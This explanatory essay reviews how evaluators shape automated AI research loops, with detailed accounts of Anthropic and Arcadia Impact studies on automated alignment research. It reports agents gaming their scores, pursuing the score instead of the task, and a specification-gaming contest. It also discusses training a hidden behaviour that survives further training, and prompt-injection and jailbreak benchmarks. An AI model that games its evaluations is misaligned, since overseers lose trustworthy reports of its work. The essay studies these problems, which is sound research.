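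An agent that relies on small tests is likely to reject good approaches. Suppose two of six approaches would work, and a small test detects a working approach 30% of the time. The agent then rejects both with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or about half the time.

The agents also had warnings, since their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in many rounds of revision. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, and both left more than half of their model budget unused.

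A rerun of the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems, except that this agent used up its budget in just over two days. It spent most of the money moving between hypotheses and had little left when it began a larger test of one of them.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon automate its own development. The agents had to produce a paper, which may have encouraged them to write up a negative result. Cong Lu, who helped create the AI Scientist, argues in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story, that more restrictive software around the model would easily fix some of the problems. The rerun doesn't settle this, since it also used general-purpose software.

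### Proposal failures and evaluation failures

Neither study isolates the evaluator. For a loop to adopt a better direction, the agent has to propose it and implement it properly, and the evaluator has to keep it. If these steps are independent, the chance of success is

P(propose) × P(implement) × P(keep)

Suppose Loop 1 has chances of 20%, 75% and 80%, while Loop 2 has chances of 80%, 75% and 20%. Both loops adopt the better direction 12% of the time. A perfect evaluator would raise the third chance to 100%, so Loop 1 would adopt the better direction only 15% of the time, while Loop 2 would adopt it 60% of the time.

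Researchers can use logs to infer which step failed. Wang and colleagues assigned each failure in FIRE-Bench to planning, implementation, execution or the final conclusion, and found that planning and conclusions caused most of them. However, a failure can originate at one stage and appear at another. For example, a coding error may appear only as a poor score. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) therefore classifies 45 kinds of failure both by the stage where they appear and by their cause, and recommends examining an agent's files as well as its final report.

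An experiment gives a clearer answer. The team can plant the same direction in three forms and run the loop many times with each.

| What the loop receives | What it still has to do | Success of Loop 1 | Success of Loop 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | Propose, implement, keep | 12% | 12% |
| A description of the idea | Implement, keep | 60% | 15% |
| Working code | Keep | 80% | 20% |

A large improvement between the first two rows means the agent rarely proposes the idea. A low success rate in the last row means the evaluator rejects the idea even when it works. InnovationEval covered the first two rows, since Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper. No model matched the original result even when it had memorised the paper or could read it, so a lack of ideas can't be the whole explanation. Giving the agents working SDPO code disguised as an ordinary proposal would have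 shown whether they could recognise a good method.

### The same proposals under two evaluators

A team can compare two evaluators directly by saving a set of proposals with their code and scoring all of them with both. The agent can't affect the difference in scores, because both evaluators score the same proposals. The team then develops the proposals on which the evaluators disagree and tests them on the target.

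Suppose the current evaluator uses short trials, an alternative uses longer ones, and there are 100 proposals.

| Verdict | Proposals | Better than the incumbent on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 6 | not tested |
| Only the current evaluator accepts | 4 | 1 |
| Only the alternative accepts | 10 | 5 |
| Both reject | 80 | not tested |

The alternative evaluator accepts five good proposals that the current one rejects, and rejects one good proposal that the current one accepts. It also makes five false acceptances, compared with the current evaluator's three. Which evaluator is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The evidence is also weak, because a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time if the two were equally good at finding good proposals.

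The 80 proposals that both evaluators reject may also include good ones, and only a random sample of them would show how many. If the two evaluators share a flaw, most of the false rejections will be in this group.

A saved set of proposals also does not capture how past rejections influence what the agent proposes next. Measuring that effect requires several complete runs with each evaluator, using the same agent and budget.

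### Warning signs

Some signs of trouble take much less computing to check than an audit.

| Warning sign | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals become more alike | The loop has stopped exploring | Whether the agent or the evaluator is responsible |
| Recent gains are smaller than the noise | Some accepted changes may be luck | Whether a better direction exists |
| Cheap and full tests rank candidates differently | The cheap test probably rejects some good candidates | Which candidates, or how much they would have added |
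| The loop abandons ideas after small tests, with most of its budget left | It could afford better tests | Whether better tests would change the verdicts |

Shrinking variety, which the study of exploration collapse also found, isn't always caused by the evaluator. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier quickly. In every run, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 ended up shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. The shorter schedule did make training faster, so the evaluator correctly accepted it. Fable went further and introduced new ideas in the same contest, which suggests that the other two models had too few ideas to propose.

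The rejection log can help explain why an agent makes few unusual proposals. If the log contains many from early in the run, the evaluator may have discouraged the agent from making more. If it contains none, the agent probably never came up with any.

Detecting small gains requires repeated runs. The CIFAR contest scored each solution over 200 runs, which makes the noise in the average about 14 times smaller than in a single run. If a loop's last ten improvements disappear when retested this way, the loop has been accepting changes that scored better by chance. It may still have the best method available, and only work on other directions can rule that out.

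Weak agreement between quick and full tests is the most direct of these signs because it concerns only the evaluator. But strong agreement is reassuring only if the comparison included unfamiliar designs as well as variants of the incumbent method.

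## Evaluators in automated alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Researchers can score some of its questions, such as how often a model says things it believes to be false, but not others, such as whether a plan for supervising very capable AI would work. Automated loops need scores, so a laboratory that relies on these loops may put most of its effort into the scored questions, even if the others matter more. People can then pass over a good direction when they choose the question, before any loop starts.

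### Which alignment questions have scores

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people can evaluate it. The table lists them.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Check whether a metric improved | Making a model less sycophantic |
| Normal science | Run experiments and test predictions | Finding out whether auditors can detect a model's hidden objective |
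| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Identifying new threats or planning an overall strategy |

Carlsmith expects conceptual research to be the hardest to automate safely, because experts have a much weaker record of settling disagreements in fields like philosophy than in natural science.

Even the scored questions in alignment rely on proxies. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that researchers ultimately want to know whether a deployed model would take harmful actions, but nobody can safely deploy a dangerous model to find out. Researchers use honesty tests and similar measures instead, then have to judge what the results imply about deployment.

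Anthropic's two studies of automated alignment research both used problems where results could be scored. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that the problem in the first study was unusually well suited to automation. In the second, the team chose widely studied failures and used only benchmarks on which the untrained model had clear room to improve. These choices made sense for an experiment, but a laboratory that chose all its research this way would never work on failures that nobody can measure yet.

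### Training a strong model from a weak one

Weak-to-strong supervision is the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) gave this problem to nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student had 4 billion. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

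The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best possible accuracy is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the best possible accuracy is 80%, and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. However, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and saw the test score each time. Because the 0.97 is the best of many results on the same test set, it probably overstates the method's quality. A keep-or-revert loop overstates the quality of its incumbent for the same reason.

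Results on new tasks are better evidence. The team applied two of the agents' methods to checking answers in mathematics and code, changing only their settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in code, which was still double the human baseline. The other had a PGR of 0.75 in mathematics but made the results worse in code. It relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

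Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method had earlier scored 0.78 on the chat task, but in this trial it gained only half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect their implementation was at fault, because they tried only one simple way of extracting the model's own preferences. The trial is therefore only weak evidence against the method.

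The agents did better when each started with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few ideas and reached a PGR almost three times the human baseline. Each condition had one team of nine agents.

Some of the agents' successes came in directions that the researchers had expected to fail, so people choosing directions in advance might have rejected them. The loop may also have rejected good directions. Reinforcement learning methods mostly failed, but Wen and colleagues think they might work with larger models. They also warn that a search guided only by scores could abandon a direction because of one unstable training run, while an agent that read the training logs could fix the settings and try again.

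### Reducing ten known failures

In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) applied a similar loop to ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), power seeking and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to design training methods for models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

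Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The loop maximised the geometric mean of these fractions, and the overall score was zero if any benchmark failed to improve. The table shows the effect for three invented methods.

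| Method | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Q | 80% | 80% | 10% | 40% |
| R | 90% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

This rule stops a method from winning by improving on one benchmark alone. But under it, R scores the same as a method that does nothing, even though R may need only one more change to become the best of the three.

The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. With the sample sizes used, it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods all lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and still passed.

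### How well the fixes held up

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The team also had a benchmark for each failure that the agents never saw, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten. The team then picked a leading method for each failure and tested it on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, where the gains persisted.

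Some held-out benchmarks were similar to the ones the agents had optimised for. The held-out benchmark for power seeking, for instance, used other games from the same collection. Petri, a tool in which an AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and then judges the response, was a more independent test. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison. However, Petri's investigator and judge were both a Claude model, as were the agents, so the agents and Petri may have missed the same problems.

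A further experiment shows why using several benchmarks matters. When a team of agents optimised for a single benchmark for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the text a model processes), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and left the model worse than before training on a third (−11.9%). Three teams that each optimised for a single jailbreak benchmark also found methods that barely carried over to others.

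The score separated poor methods from decent ones better than it ranked the decent ones. On Petri's deception scale, where 10 is worst, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-leaderboard method 5.4 and the top method 5.7. Prompt injection showed a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of these two failures, so they can't rule out small gains near the top. If the pattern is general, a loop that always builds on the leading method is choosing it based on score differences that mean little.

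### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in AI safety and a paper on one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and proposed 30 ideas covering seven failures. Chen's team implemented every idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the researchers. But the 20% is an average over six researchers' proposals, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Both of those methods centred on training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it.

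The agents could try about 150 methods per failure and report the best, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The result has the same problem as comparing a tuned incumbent with an untuned challenger, and Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct comparison.

In a fairer test, the agents started 30 new runs from a human idea, implemented it faithfully and then tried to improve it. In another 30 runs, they chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores, so starting from a human idea did not help or do any clear harm.

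Giving a team several different human ideas did not help either. On jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues compared teams that had no human idea, one shared idea or five different ones, with seven runs of each. They measured how evenly the teams spread their attempts over eight families of methods. Teams with five ideas began with a spread equivalent to using about 3.7 families equally, compared with 2.8 for teams with one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the run all the teams had fallen to the equivalent of about 1.3 families.

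The experiment tests human ideas only as starting points, because the instructions let agents abandon the original idea after a fair try. The teams soon settled into much the same kind of method. It is unclear why different starting directions helped in the weak-to-strong study but not in this experiment, since the problems, models and instructions all differed.

### Convergence on familiar methods

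Most runs in the ten-failure study concentrated on one established method. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique from earlier research. But on jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, the agents switched to a different training method when it began to score better, so the concentration doesn't prove that the loop was stuck.

Few proposals used reinforcement learning, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the 30-minute limit on training time. The limit could also affect the choice of problems. They note that some serious failures may appear only when an AI agent works for days, and a loop would need far longer trials to make progress on those.

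In another experiment, the loop trained only on proposals that an AI judge considered surprising. The winning methods scored as well as or better than those from ordinary runs. In the Petri tests, the more novel method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The power-seeking result suggests that the ordinary run missed a better direction, although the agents may never have proposed it. Because the Petri results were mixed, the experiment gives no general reason to favour novelty.

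### Three case studies from Arcadia Impact

Three case studies published in 2026 by the alignment team at Arcadia Impact had less clear-cut results. In each, a group of Claude agents worked on an alignment task and submitted a couple of hundred pieces of work, which an evaluator scored.

In one case study, the agents had to teach a model new concepts without making it less coherent. The score rose steadily, and the researcher, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had stayed focused. The team later paused copies of the agents' conversations and asked the agents what they were trying to achieve. Their answers showed that some had, for periods, been pursuing the score instead of the task.

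The second task was to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. The agents reached the maximum score almost at once, so the score could no longer guide them. They designed harder tests and found a method that succeeded on them. A second run went much the same way. The team considers this its best case study by far and thinks the agents did well because they were free to pursue the purpose of the task. Two runs of one task can't establish this explanation, but they show that a loop can make progress after its official score stops being useful.

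In the third task, agents gathered evidence for a claim about Claude's influence on AI safety researchers and wrote a blog post, which language models judged. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. The researcher offered the agents a separately written draft to build on. They submitted it, saw that it scored poorly and went back to their earlier work. Nobody has shown that the researcher's draft was better, but the agents dropped a new starting point after a single score from an unreliable judge.

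People also misjudged these runs in both directions. The researcher on the first task was too positive. On the third, the researcher dismissed an entire rerun, but the team later found stretches of real research in it. The agents' reports became so full of private jargon that even good work was hard to recognise.

Some agents in both Anthropic studies and in Arcadia Impact's runs tried to game their scores, which is another reason to retest a winning method on data not used in the search.

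### Does progress on scored problems help with the rest?

One reason to automate scored problems is that, as Wen and colleagues argue, time spent on well-specified problems leaves researchers less time for "vaguer, riskier bets" that need human judgement. Agents are also cheaper. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 an hour for a researcher.

Carlsmith adds that automated experiments could improve the methods people use to judge unscored work. For example, researchers could test whether physicists from other fields can use an AI model to reach the right conclusions about recent string theory results that the model has not seen. They could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people spot them. In both experiments, researchers would use known answers to test skills people need when there is no answer to check.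 Anthropic similarly hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could help train agents to evaluate vaguer research.

Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic. They worry about what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. An agent trained on human approval learns to produce work that people approve of, so its remaining errors on these tasks will tend to be ones that reviewers don't notice. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but an error in alignment research could lead a laboratory to deploy a dangerous model before anyone discovers the mistake.

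They also worry about how people combine results. Ten papers that each conclude a model is safe may all rely on the same false assumption, much as a panel of AI judges can share a mistake. A loop that produces hundreds of similar papers therefore adds much less evidence than hundreds of independent papers would.

Bowkis and colleagues count choosing between research directions among these hard-to-supervise tasks. A method that succeeds on benchmarks can attract more work and become standard without good evidence that it works on problems that have no benchmarks. The risk grows if agents also design the benchmarks, because a flaw in a new metric would affect all later research that optimises it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes agents that already build benchmarks from start to finish. An AI judge reviews each benchmark, and the researchers also test it on AI solvers whose results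 the building agent never sees.

The two sides agree on a good deal. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument as a reason to start with failures that have benchmarks, and they say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They put this limit in the title of another version of their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Carlsmith thinks a convincing argument for an AI system's safety will always require some conceptual judgement.

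Held-out tests address only part of the objection. They are good at detecting a method that works on one benchmark and nowhere else, as the prompt-injection experiment shows. But they offer little protection against a failure that nobody has thought of or knows how to measure, because someone has to know what to test.

The argument about researchers' time depends on what people do with the hours they save. Suppose five of ten researchers work on scored questions and five on unscored ones, and a loop takes over the scored work. If everyone moves to the unscored questions, the effort on those doubles. If the loop is so productive that eight people end up designing benchmarks and checking its results, only two are left for the unscored questions. Wen and colleagues expect evaluation design to become the main bottleneck. Neither Anthropic study measured where the saved time went, so a laboratory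 that makes this argument should track how many people work on unscored questions.

### What became of the rejected directions

None of these studies reports a systematic attempt to develop the directions its evaluator rejected. Chen and colleagues come closest by describing some rejected candidates in detail. In one week-long run, agents tried to reduce ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The best accepted candidate scored 21.6, while a rejected one scored 48.0 and did better on nine of the ten failures. The evaluator rejected the higher-scoring candidate because it refused too many harmless requests.

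That was a good reason not to deploy the candidate, but not necessarily to stop working on it. Further work might have reduced the refusals while keeping most of the safety gains, or the gains might have depended on the refusals. Chen and colleagues think a method that gets larger gains without more refusals may well exist, but they don't report trying to develop one from this candidate.

The ten-failure study would suit an audit of rejected methods because the agents described every method before training and saved the code with the results. At 30 minutes per trial, giving 40 rejected methods nine more trials each would take about 180 hours of training on one processor. The audit could show whether the loop had missed better ways to reduce these ten failures. It would not cover the alignment questions that nobody gave to the loop because they had no score.
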